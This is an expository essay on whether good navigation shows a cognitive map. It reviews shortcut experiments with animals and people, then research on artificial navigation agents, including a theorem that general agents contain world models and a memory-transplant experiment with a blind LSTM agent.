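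The lamp makes more difference in people. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for 60 participants. Each walked the training route seven times to find a picture of a packet of crisps, and then faced 18 new corridors. One group had even lighting and no lamp, so no beacon marked the goal, and did not favour the corridor that led to it. A second group saw a lamp above the goal throughout and was more likely to choose a corridor in the goal's direction. For a third group, the experimenters moved the lamp before the test. Wilson and Wilson concluded that this group chose unsystematically, following neither the goal nor the lamp, but Duvelle and Grieves say that many participants headed for the moved lamp.

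After the test, the participants returned to the training maze and pointed to where they thought the goal was. The group that had taken the shortcut most often was no more accurate than the other two. Participants also drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whether or not they had taken the shortcut. A person can therefore know the layout and still not choose the direct corridor, so failing a shortcut test is weak evidence against a map. Duvelle and Grieves also consider the sunburst maze an unreliable test, and think that the wider case for cognitive maps rests on other evidence.

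### A shortcut from two stored vectors

Even a perfectly reliable shortcut could come from subtracting one stored vector from another. Suppose a mouse always enters an arena by the same door. Take the door as the origin, and give every place two coordinates: centimetres to the right of the door and centimetres straight ahead. The mouse finds food at A = (-20, 80) on some days and at B = (20, 50) on others. It keeps track of its position by path integration, and it stores these two vectors and nothing else. When it is at B and wants to go to A, it can subtract:

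A - B = (-20, 80) - (20, 50) = (-40, 30)

The direct line to A is therefore 50 cm long and runs 40 cm to the left and 30 cm ahead. The mouse remembers only four numbers about the arena, and none of them is about a wall, a landmark or any place between A and B. If an experimenter built a wall across the line, the subtraction would give the same answer and the mouse would run into it.

The mouse can manage with even less. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a simulated insect that cannot subtract one stored vector from another. It has a running total of its own movements, and to reach a food site it walks until this total matches the vector stored for that site. At every step it heads along

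heading = stored vector of the goal - running total

At the door the running total is (0, 0), so a mouse using this rule to reach A heads along (-20, 80), as usual. At B the total is (20, 50). If the mouse finds no food there and its goal switches to A, the rule gives (-40, 30), the same shortcut as before. The simulated insect did this in the other direction, going straight to site B after finding site A empty. The same rule leads to a familiar site from home or from anywhere else, as long as the running total is accurate.

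Path integration could also account for shortcuts in the sunburst maze, since a rat would need only the vector from the start to the food. But path integration is imprecise, so rats relying on it should also have chosen the paths next to the shortcut fairly often. Tolman's rats chose those paths less often than expected by chance, so path integration explains his result no better than the other explanations do.

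In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment very similar to the worked example. The arena was 120 cm across, with 100 holes in the floor, one of which held food. Eight mice, always entering by the same door, learned to find food at A over 18 trials and then at B over 8 more. The experimenters then removed all the food. Five of the eight mice ran to B and from there to A.

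This design excludes beacons and other external cues better than most. The experimenters washed and turned the floor between trials and spread crumbs beneath it to mask the smell of the food. In separate tests, mice learned a food site just as well in total darkness, with fans drawing the air out of their home cages. Another eight mice learned both sites and then entered from the opposite side of the arena. They ran to where B, and then A, would have been if the whole arena had turned with the door. The mice were evidently relying on their own movements.

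The design only partly rules out a previously rewarded response. No mouse had earned food by running from B to A, but three of the five that made the run had gone from A to B during training, so only the direction was new to them. The design also doesn't rule out vector arithmetic, and Xu and colleagues give the subtraction above as how a mouse might compute the shortcut. They call the result a cognitive map because their criterion for one is an unrehearsed shortcut.

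Some definitions of a cognitive map support them. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a review of animal navigation, reports that most investigators require at least that an animal represent several places in a single coordinate system and can compute paths between arbitrary points in it. A mouse with two vectors from the same door has three places in one coordinate system. But the mice do not meet O'Keefe and Nadel's definition, which requires an animal to work out where it is from its surroundings. Other mice failed to learn the food site when the door changed from trial to trial and only four symbols on the walls could show where the food was. After 14 trials their paths were still about 15 times the direct distance, compared with 1.4 times for mice that always used the same door. Xu and colleagues suggest that the symbols may not have been striking enough, and note that rats have solved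 a similar problem in a water maze.

### The honeybee dispute

Insect biologists have argued over these explanations for decades. In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees took new shortcuts between two foraging sites. Later experimenters could repeat this only when bees at one site could see prominent landmarks at the other, so Gould's bees may have used a landmark as a beacon rather than relying on a map.

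Randolf Menzel and colleagues later used radar to follow individual bees over open fields. They caught bees about to leave a feeder for the hive and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew the direction and distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. When this failed, they flew in loops, and then most flew straight to the hive, though some went by way of the feeder. In other experiments, bees that knew one feeder learned of a second site from another bee's dance, and some flew directly from the first to the second. Jacobs and Menzel report that with both sites 650 m from the hive, bees took this shortcut when the sites were 30° apart as seen from the hive (about 340 m from each other), but not when they were 60° apart (650 m). With both sites 300 m from the hive, they also took it at 60° (300 m). Jacobs and Menzel regard this flexibility as strong support for a map.

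Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect also reproduces the flights home after a displacement. It searches until it comes across a familiar landmark, then flies in the direction it has stored for that landmark. Jacobs and Menzel object that an account based on vectors leaves landmarks out of the bee's memory. This model includes landmarks but doesn't store their positions relative to one another. The flights by way of the feeder are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner have to assume that those bees alternate between wanting to go out and wanting to go home, and they admit that they don't know why the outbound motivation would be active.

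*Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, 2014) describes a test to decide between these accounts. A bee takes its compass directions from the sun and corrects for the time of day. If its internal clock is slow, its compass is wrong, and so is any stored instruction such as "at this landmark, fly north for 100 m". A bee that steers by the position of the hive relative to the surrounding terrain should be unaffected by the clock delay. The researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours to delay their clocks, then released them in a flat field.

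The clock-shifted bees set off in a direction that differed from the controls' by 62° on average. An error of this size would leave a bee about 103 m from its target after a 100 m flight. But once the bees had noticed that they were not at the hive, 19 of the 24 clock-shifted bees got home, compared with 11 of the 13 controls, and their flight times were similar. If the anaesthetic did turn the compass, this result is strong evidence against the idea that bees store home directions relative to the sun. The statistical case for "no difference" is weaker than the title suggests. The data were about 3.5 times as likely under no difference as under an alternative that allowed anything from no effect to a devastating one, but only 1.05 times as likely as under an alternative in which the clock shift lowered the success rate by at most 20 percentage points.

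In a reply published the same year, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) argued that the test had ruled out only one alternative to a cognitive map. Insects can also find their way by comparing what they see with remembered views and moving to reduce the difference. This needs neither a compass nor a map, so a clock shift would not affect it. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline around the field and compared the view from the feeder towards the hive with the views from two release points. At both points, the best match lay close to the direction of the hive. They also questioned whether the anaesthetic had shifted the bees' compass at all. It might instead have erased the stored vector, after which some of the bees headed for the feeder they had been trained on.

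The critics wrote that proof of a map requires, at the very least, results that no other known mechanism can explain. Cheeseman and colleagues designed their first experiment so that the skyline rose no more than 2° above the horizon, which they considered too little for a bee to see. But the bees could still see patterns on the ground. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, a later review, attributes the bees' recovery to ground structures that were "spatially related to the location of the hive". The critics could agree that the ground guided the bees, but they dispute that a bee has to know those spatial relations, since matching views might be enough.

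More recent work has reduced the disagreement between the two sides but not resolved it. According to *The internal maps of insects*, models of insect navigation have converged on a small set of procedures that account for most of the behaviour. These models store vectors and views, but they contain no links between places and no associations between a view and a vector. The review adds that some experimental evidence doesn't fit these models and may point to a more integrated map. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees keep several vectors in long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar place to get home. A bee with this ability has the vectors it would need for the two-vector shortcut, but the finding doesn't establish whether it combines them.

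### Bats and chimpanzees

A wild animal has usually been to many places before anyone starts to watch it, so it may already know a route that looks like a new shortcut. In 2020, Lee Harten, Yossi Yovel and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking young Egyptian fruit bats from their first flight outdoors. Some of the bats flew direct routes that they had never taken before. Tracking them from the first flight rules out a familiar route more convincingly than most field studies can. In the same year, Sivan Toledo, Ran Nathan and colleagues reported tracking 172 wild bats over four years. The bats rarely searched at random and often took long, straight flights to particular trees, including shortcuts. The researchers also moved some of the bats to new release sites, and used simulations and analyses of the flight paths to argue against strategies that don't require a map.

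These studies cover distances of kilometres, where a map would be most useful, but experimenters cannot remove the hills and lights that a flying bat can see. It is therefore hard to rule out that the bats steer by a distant landmark near their destination. A bat that stored a vector from its roost to each tree could also work out a shortcut between two trees by subtracting one vector from the other, as the mouse does.

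In Emil Menzel's 1973 experiment with young chimpanzees, one experimenter carried an animal around a large outdoor enclosure while another hid food in 18 places. After its release, the chimpanzee collected most of the food, taking a more economical route than the one along which it had been carried. A learned sequence of movements can't explain this, because the animal had not walked the training route itself and did not retrace it. But the chimpanzees already knew the enclosure, so they had probably walked between many of its trees and bushes before, and they could have approached a remembered landmark near each piece of food. Their efficient order of visits shows that they remembered many places at once, which is a stronger result than a single shortcut, but it doesn't show how they chose the next place.

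### What a good test requires

Bouchekioua, Kosaki and colleagues (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain*, list four criteria for a valid test of whether an animal can take a new route:

1. The animal takes the route on the first trial, before it can learn from the test itself.
2. The choice does not repeat a response that earned a reward in training.
3. No cue that the animal has directly associated with the goal is available, which excludes beacons.
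4. Simple path integration cannot explain the choice.

They think a rat experiment by William Roberts and colleagues met all four. The maze had opaque walls and a ceiling, and the experimenters turned it to a random orientation before each trial, washed it afterwards, and played white noise to cover any sounds. The rats first learned to travel between three boxes, A, B and D. Half of them then learned to get from B to a new box, C. In the test, the experimenters let each rat eat a little food in C, carried the rat to D in an opaque container, and offered it two paths that it had never seen. The rats that had learned the way from B to C chose the path that led to C, and the others did not. The correct path required a right turn, but the way from B to C had required a left turn, so the rats were not repeating a rewarded movement. The rats also had no running total of the journey to reverse,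 because the experimenters had carried them to D.

Bouchekioua and colleagues accept that these rats took a new route, but they explain it without a map. In their account, a rat stores the vectors it has learned and joins any two that share a place. For example, it can add the vector from D to B to the vector from B to C to get the vector from D to C. This resembles higher-order conditioning, in which an animal learns that a tone goes with a light, then that the light goes with food, and afterwards responds to the tone as if it predicted food. This process can meet all four criteria, including the fourth, which excludes a running total, because it combines stored vectors instead.

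Bouchekioua and colleagues suggest a test for people. Someone with a cognitive map could draw the route between two places, whereas someone with only joined vectors could only point and estimate the distance. This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a person who can give the direction and distance to every place can plot them all on paper. The plot would still not show what lies between the places.

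Obstacles are therefore more informative than open ground. Yirka (2021), in *Experiments challenge cognitive-map hypothesis in mice*, describes experiments by Philip Shamash and colleagues in which a sudden noise sent mice running to a shelter across a cage. When a wall blocked the direct line, the mice learned to run to the end of the wall and then to the shelter. After the experimenters removed the wall, the mice kept running to where its end had been, even when they had time to look around first, so they were not simply reacting to the sight of the wall. The researchers concluded that the mice had memorised a waypoint, or subgoal, and were not consulting a map. An up-to-date map would have sent them straight to the shelter. Their escapes are not evidence of such a map, though the mice might still have had one, since a frightened animal may use the quickest strategy it has.

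A researcher could separate the main explanations by giving one animal several problems. For the mouse that knows A and B, they might be a clear line between the two sites, a wall across that line which the mouse has explored but cannot sense from B, and a start from a new door with familiar landmarks in view. The explanations predict different behaviour:

| What the animal has | Clear line from B to A | Known wall across the line | Start from a new door |
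|---|---|---|---|
| A learned sequence of turns | Does not take it | Does not apply | Runs to the wrong place |
| Vectors from the old door and a running total | Takes it | Runs into the wall | Runs to the wrong place |
| A graph of known links | Keeps to known paths | Goes round by known paths | Reaches A if it recognises the new start |
| A map with walls and landmarks | Takes it | Goes round by the shorter side | Reaches A directly |

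The clear line, the classic shortcut test, does not distinguish the second row from the fourth, but the wall and the new door do if the animal cannot see A or a landmark beside it. Even one problem can rule out a specific mechanism if the rival mechanisms predict different behaviour. For example, the mice that entered from the opposite side ran to the wrong place, which showed that they were not using landmarks. Such tests also show what an animal can do, whatever the mechanism.

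An animal that solved all three problems would have shown the flexible behaviour that Tolman introduced comprehensive maps to explain. It could do this by searching a map, or by using a large collection of separately learned vectors, views and detours. Behavioural tests can distinguish the two only in situations where they lead to different choices, and there may be very few of these if the collection is rich enough.

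## What good navigation by artificial agents shows

Behavioural tests are easier to run on artificial agents than on animals. Researchers can choose the buildings an agent trains in, log every step it takes, and repeat a trial thousands of times. If good performance alone could establish that a navigator has a map, artificial agents should provide the clearest cases.

### Maze agents that return to a goal

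*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) trained agents in simulated mazes with a first-person view. Each time an agent reached the goal, it reappeared elsewhere in the maze and had to find the goal again, as often as it could before time ran out. An agent that remembered where the goal was should reach it faster on later trips than on its first.

One maze had the shape of a capital I, with the goal hidden in one of four arms. An agent without memory, which responded only to the current image, took 9.3 seconds to find the goal and 9.0 seconds on average to find it again. An agent with an LSTM took 15.3 seconds and then 3.2. Memory helped the agent return to the goal, but it only had to remember which arm held the goal. The maze's layout never changed, so any knowledge of it could have been in the weights.

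How much memory helped depended on the task. In a small maze whose goal moved between episodes, one of the best agents cut its time to the goal from 14.0 seconds to 7.1, but in a larger maze of this kind the time fell only from 15.4 to 15.0. When the goal never moved, the agent without memory earned 83% of a professional game player's score in the small maze. Mirowski and colleagues suggested that it might have learned a fixed reaction to each view, or just to follow walls. They warned that performance alone does not necessarily show that an agent has learned to locate itself or map its surroundings.

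Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested a simplified version of one of these agents to see whether it gathers information about a maze and then exploits it. They used two measures:

latency ratio = time to reach the goal first / average time to reach it again

distance inefficiency = distance travelled on return trips / shortest possible distance

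An agent that exploits what it has found should have a latency ratio well above 1 and a distance inefficiency close to 1. The latency ratio means little when the goal never moves, because the agent has already learned the goal's location in training. The researchers made the task harder in five stages.

| Start | Goal | Maze | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Took nearly the shortest path |
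| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Took nearly the shortest path |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Generally returned faster, but not by the shortest path |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Generally returned faster, but not by the shortest path |
| Random | Random | Varied, from 1,000 training mazes | Returned no faster, and by roundabout paths |

In 100 mazes that the agent had never seen, Dhiman and colleagues again found no measurable use of map information. Training on 100 mazes instead of 10 raised the agent's reward in these mazes, but training on 500 or 1,000 brought no further gain. They suspected that the agent had learned a way of exploring that works tolerably in an average maze. In a simple square maze with two routes to the goal, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time and mostly set off in whatever direction it was facing.

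The agent therefore earned its reward in new mazes by searching well, which the reward alone would not have shown. However, the result covers only one kind of network, and more training might have changed it. A year later, Wijmans and colleagues found that their DD-PPO agents were still improving after hundreds of millions of training steps, and judged that earlier studies had stopped training one or two orders of magnitude too soon.

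### Near-perfect scores without a mapping module

The DD-PPO agents trained for 2.5 billion steps, which would take a person about 80 years at one step per second. Training took less than three days on 64 graphics processors. The trained agents reach nearly every goal in unfamiliar buildings, although nobody designed any part of them to build a map.

However, the PointGoal task does not require this agent to remember where a goal was or find its way back to one, which the maze agent failed to do. The agent receives the goal's position relative to its body at every step, and the episode ends when it arrives.

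Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, investigated how much of the success depends on the position sensor. In a more realistic version of the task, the agent has no such sensor, its camera is noisy, and its movements are imprecise. Early attempts to apply the standard methods to this version succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. When Partsey and colleagues restored perfect position sensing but kept all the noise, success rose to 99.8%. The agent's SPL was 80%, compared with 84% for a planner that had the true floor plan. (Even the planner can't reach 100%, because imprecise movements push it off the shortest path.)

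They then replaced the position sensor with a separate network that does path integration. It compares successive camera images to estimate how the robot has moved, then updates the goal's relative position. Success on the realistic benchmark rose to 94%, from a previous best of about 71%, and SPL rose from 53% to 74%. Like a desert ant, the agent relies heavily on a single, continually updated vector. It still has to get around walls, but it may not need a detailed view of them, since a blind agent reaches about 95% of its goals.

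Partsey and colleagues concluded that explicit mapping may be unnecessary for navigation. They use "explicit" to mean a mapping mechanism that an engineer designed, as opposed to spatial understanding that emerges in training. Their result is therefore compatible with a learned map in the LSTM, and equally compatible with a good rule for getting around obstacles combined with a reliable vector to the goal. An SPL within four points of the planner's doesn't favour either explanation, because we don't know how well an agent could do on this benchmark without a map.

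By 2022 researchers largely regarded the idealised PointGoal task as solved, so in later studies Janny, Simmons-Edler, Feng and their colleagues looked more closely at how recurrent agents behave and what they remember. The ordinary GRU agent kept re-entering a blocked branch, which suggests that a recurrent agent may still fail to use what it has just learned about a particular place.

### Valid directions from an incoherent map

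A navigator can also give excellent directions that don't fit together as a map. The Manhattan taxi models of Vafa and colleagues raise the same problem of inferring a map from performance, although they aren't recurrent. Each model receives a start and a destination among 4,580 intersections and produces a sequence of compass directions. The model trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time, and a decoder could recover the current intersection from the model's internal activity 91% of the time.

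The usual test of such a model is whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues showed how weak this test is with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

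They therefore proposed two stricter tests, which look at whole sequences of moves:

- **Compression.** Two routes that end at the same place should allow the same continuations. In the square corridor, "north, east" and "east, north" both lead from A to C, so a model that allows a turn south after one of them should also allow it after the other.
- **Distinction.** Routes that end at different places should allow different continuations, and the model should get these differences right.

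A perfect score on either test is 1. The model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 for compression and between 0.20 and 0.35 on the two measures of distinction. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50 for compression and about 1 for distinction, but it still often treated one intersection as two different places depending on the route taken to it. These scores depend on the probability threshold above which a turn counts as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial sequences instead to avoid such a threshold.

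Detours also affected the two models very differently. The table gives each model's share of valid routes when the researchers replaced some of its turns with random legal ones.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Without detours, the share of valid routes does not distinguish the models. Similarly, Tolman's strip maps and comprehensive maps lead to different behaviour only when the environment changes.

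The reconstructed street map is harder to interpret. To draw it, the researchers kept every intersection in its true position and added false streets only when the model's directions left no alternative. They illustrated the impossible streets with the map from the random-walk model, which coped well with detours. To check whether occasional errors could explain the false streets, they corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one.

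This control rules out randomly scattered errors, but a navigator with a good map can also lose its place, as the sister model of Beckmann and colleagues sometimes did. It may then give several directions in a row that would be correct from a different intersection. An incoherent map reconstructed from a model's outputs is therefore good evidence that the model behaves unreliably, but weaker evidence that it lacks a coherent internal map.

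In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave trained models small new tasks and observed how the models generalised. One transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, but when it was trained to predict gravitational forces it did poorly, and its predictions implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. It could predict orbits without relying on anything like Newton's laws.

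In their simplest spatial task, the researchers trained several networks, some of them recurrent, to predict moves along a line of up to five positions, where the options were left, right and stay. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The researchers then randomly labelled each position 0 or 1, trained each network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an LSTM scored 0.78, a simpler recurrent network 0.57 and a transformer 0.48. An LSTM that hadn't first been trained to predict moves scored 0.46, so that training had taught the LSTM something about position.

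That is encouraging for recurrent agents, though these networks had no goals to reach. All the networks tended to confuse positions with the same legal moves, such as the three in the middle of the line. The test is also limited because new training changes the weights, so a network could track its position for the original task and still not build on that when it learns a new one.

### A proof that general agents contain world models

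These examples are reasons not to infer a map from a score. The strongest argument for inferring one comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025). In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued instead that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, since an agent can always consult the world itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments for other agents, cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models.

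A "world model" here is a table of transition probabilities. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, it gives the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. If the states are places in a building, the table records where each step leads, so it contains at least a cognitive graph.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. There are at least two actions.
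2. The agent observes the complete state of the environment, and its policy involves no randomness.
3. The agent accepts goals made up of several subgoals in order, and choices between such sequences. A subgoal may be due now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
4. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 - δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

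Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ - P| ≤ √( 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the agent handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1. The estimate will then be within 0.07 of the true value. If the failure rate is 0.9, the possible error grows to 0.20, but it falls back to 0.07 if the agent maintains that failure rate on goals of depth 901. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore have learned an accurate model if that rate stays the same on very long goals.

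The proof works by giving the agent choices that depend on the unknown probability. Imagine that the door from A to B in the square corridor sticks, and lets the agent through on 70% of its attempts. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure could recover it as follows:

1. Choose a number k and offer the agent a choice of two goals. It can turn left, then try the door ten times and get through at most k times. Or it can turn right, then try the door ten times and get through more than k times.
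2. Note only which way the agent turns first. This reveals which goal it has chosen, so it doesn't have to make the ten attempts.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise it by one each time. For small k, a good agent turns right, because it is likely to get through more than k times.
4. Find the value of k at which the agent switches to the left. The chance of getting through more than six times is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%, so an optimal agent switches at k = 7.
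5. Subtract one half and divide by the number of attempts, which gives (7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7.

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, where the theorem limits the error to about 0.14. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table. For a door that always opens or never does, the error bound is zero, so the procedure recovers the exact probability.

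Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As they increased the agent's experience from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals of depth 50. The procedure worked even though the agent violated the fourth assumption by failing completely at some goals. But they had built this agent to learn transition probabilities explicitly and plan with them. The experiment confirms that the procedure can extract a model from an agent that has one. It didn't test whether agents learn a model when they aren't designed to.

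### How far the theorem applies to recurrent navigators

A PointGoal agent meets few of these assumptions. It sees only its immediate surroundings, and each episode may put it in a different building. Its goals all have the form "eventually reach this point", which has a depth of 1, so n - 1 is zero and the theorem's bound is useless. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent whose goals concern only the result of its next action can be optimal even if nothing about any transition probability can be inferred from its choices.

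Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the original theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't observe the complete state, as long as δ is below one half. This seems to bring recurrent agents within the theorem's scope, but the best policy in the proof chooses its first action carefully and then moves at random. Because the goals have no time limit, random wandering eventually gets the agent to the door as often as necessary. The agent has to know how likely the door is to open to choose its first action well, but it doesn't have to know its own location.

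Cifuentes points out this oddity. It arises because the goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might become false if slow agents were penalised. SPL penalises detours heavily, and a random wanderer would score close to zero on it. The extended theorem therefore uses a quite different standard of competence from the one that PointGoal agents meet.

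### Whether the agent consults the recovered model

Even for an agent that satisfies every assumption, the theorem does not establish what mechanism the agent uses. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

A designer with a complete model of a building could work out the best action for every goal and every history of events, write the answers in a table, and throw the model away. An agent that looks up its actions in this table has an optimal policy, so the recovery procedure will yield an accurate model of the building. Yet no part of the agent represents the door between A and B, because the information is spread over many separate instructions. Changing one instruction changes the agent's choice in one situation, whereas deleting the link between A and B in an agent that searches a stored list of connections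 changes every route that would have used it.

The recovered model supports something close to the information claim. It comes from the agent's choices, so it can't be information that has no effect on behaviour, like the information about wall texture in the rat's brain. But the use claim requires a stored quantity that an experimenter can change to see how behaviour responds. The recovered model summarises the policy, and the agent may contain no separate quantity that corresponds to it.

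One reply is that no real network could hold such a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of limited size that handles them all must reuse information across goals, and storing the layout once and searching it would be an efficient way to do so. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to use a model, but it assumes a size limit that the theorem doesn't include. The argument is also weaker for narrow agents. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition, and a modest table could hold the answers to those. A PointGoal agent faces many buildings but only one kind of goal, and a general rule for getting around obstacles might need fewer resources than a map.

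The procedure can also miss a model that an agent uses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a good model may plan badly, in which case its choices would not reveal the model, although a decoder might.

The theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover buildings that change, where an agent with a map would have the clearest advantage over one with a table.

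## An agent without sight and the memory it passes on

We cannot tell what an agent has stored from its score or from a model recovered from its choices, so Wijmans and colleagues examined the memory itself. They let an agent cross an unfamiliar house, copied its hidden state on arrival, and gave the copy to a second agent that had to make the same trip. The second agent took a much shorter path than the first. Wijmans (2022) had already described this effect in a doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation*.

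### A navigator that senses only its own movement

An animal may steer by landmarks, stars or smells, and field researchers can seldom exclude them all. Wijmans and colleagues excluded them by building an agent that has no access to any. Its body is a cylinder 0.2 m wide in a simulated copy of a real house. It has no camera and no sense of touch, and at each step it receives only these inputs:

- the goal's coordinates relative to the starting point
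- its own current position relative to the starting point
- its heading relative to the direction it faced at the start
- its distance from the goal, capped at 0.5 m, so that this number changes only when the agent has almost arrived (without it the agent did not learn to stop reliably)
- its own previous action

The simulator adds up the agent's movements without error and gives the agent the running total, which a desert ant has to compute for itself.

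The network is an LSTM with three layers. Each layer carries two lists of 512 numbers from step to step, so the whole memory is 3 × 2 × 512 = 3,072 numbers. Nothing in the design resembles a grid or a floor plan. The reward closely resembled the one in the DD-PPO work, and training took about 2 billion steps in 483 buildings. The researchers then tested the agent on 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings, with goals up to 30 m away. They left out goals it could have reached by an almost straight walk.

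The blind agent reached 95.1% of its goals, with an SPL of 62.9%. Another team's agent, which had a depth camera, had a similar success rate (94.0%) but a much higher SPL (83.0%). The blind agent therefore succeeded about as often but took less direct routes.

For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues ran the Bug algorithm, a rule from the 1980s for robots that know only their own position. A robot using it heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, follows the wall until it gets past, and heads for the goal again. Choosing whether to turn left or right at the wall is hard, so the researchers gave the algorithm an oracle that always picked the better side. With this help it reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46%. The learned agent had a considerably higher SPL without an oracle. It must have learned something that the Bug algorithm lacks. That could be a map, but it could just as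 easily be a better rule for leaving walls, or habits that suit ordinary floor plans.

### Bumping into walls and remembering them

The blind agent also follows walls, spending most of an episode close to one even though its reward favours straight paths. Wijmans and colleagues say this is because a blind agent in an unknown building can find obstacles only by bumping into them. The agent they trained in a single building with fixed coordinates didn't follow walls and took nearly the shortest path every time.

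Following a wall requires noticing collisions, but the agent has no collision sensor. It could infer them, since a step forward that doesn't change its position as expected has probably ended at a wall. To test whether it does, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which takes a learned weighted sum of the numbers in the agent's memory, to detect whether the last action had caused a collision. The classifier was 98% accurate on new data, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using only ten of the 3,072 numbers gave 96% accuracy. When the researchers plotted these ten, the memory states fell into four clusters: collisions, free steps forward, and the two kinds of turn.

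No single observation shows whether the agent has just collided with something, because detecting a collision means comparing the present position with the previous one. The network has therefore computed this information. But the classifier deals only with the latest action, so its success doesn't show that the agent remembers where it hit walls earlier. The researchers also didn't change the ten numbers to see whether the agent would then behave as if it had hit something.

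Another test measured how far back the agent's useful memory goes. At each step, the researchers rebuilt the memory from a blank state using only the last k observations, and let the agent act on the result. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal, even though its inputs included its own position and the goal's, presumably because it could not detect when it was stuck. Its performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 m on average.

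The agent doesn't normally have its memory rebuilt in the middle of a trip, so this may not be an exact measure. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained new agents with a fixed memory length from the start. These did better than the original agent with its memory cut to the same length, but even with 256 steps of memory, the most they could feasibly train, they did worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

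These results show that the agent's actions depend on events from hundreds of steps earlier, but not how much it remembers about those events. A navigator following a long wall might need to remember only where it met the wall and which way it turned, which a few numbers could store.

### The memory transplant

Wijmans and colleagues modelled their main experiment on Emil Menzel's chimpanzees, which had been carried past hidden food and later collected it by a more economical route. A trial works as follows:

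1. The first agent walks from a start S to a goal T in a building that is new to it. If it fails, which happens in about 5% of cases, the researchers drop the episode.
2. They copy its complete memory at the moment of arrival.
3. They put a second agent at S, facing the way the first agent faced when it arrived at T, and load the copy as its starting memory. The second agent has the same body, inputs and network design, and uses the same coordinates.
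4. The second agent walks to T. In another version of the task, it starts at T and walks back to S.

The second agent has its own weights, learned by the same procedure as the first agent's, except that it began every training episode with a memory from the first agent. The second agent's reward did not affect the first agent, so the first agent never learned to leave a memory that would help a successor. The test buildings were new to both agents, so any information the second agent had about a specific building at the start must have come from the transplanted memory.

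The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It rarely followed walls and took much more direct paths. It did equally well on the return trip, within the margin of error.

Two controls show how much of this gain is due to the memory. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory, all zeros. In the other, it started with the memory of an untrained LSTM with random weights, which the researchers had led along the first agent's path. This control tests whether an LSTM's architecture alone lets it store useful information about a path. The second agent did no better with this memory than with an empty one. With the trained agent's memory, it scored about 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success than in either control.

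| Navigator | Memory at the start | SPL, outward trip | Detour removal, outward | Detour removal, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Empty | 62.9% | | |
| Second agent | Empty | about 72% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Second agent | From an untrained network | about 72% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Second agent | From the trained first agent | 85.0% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

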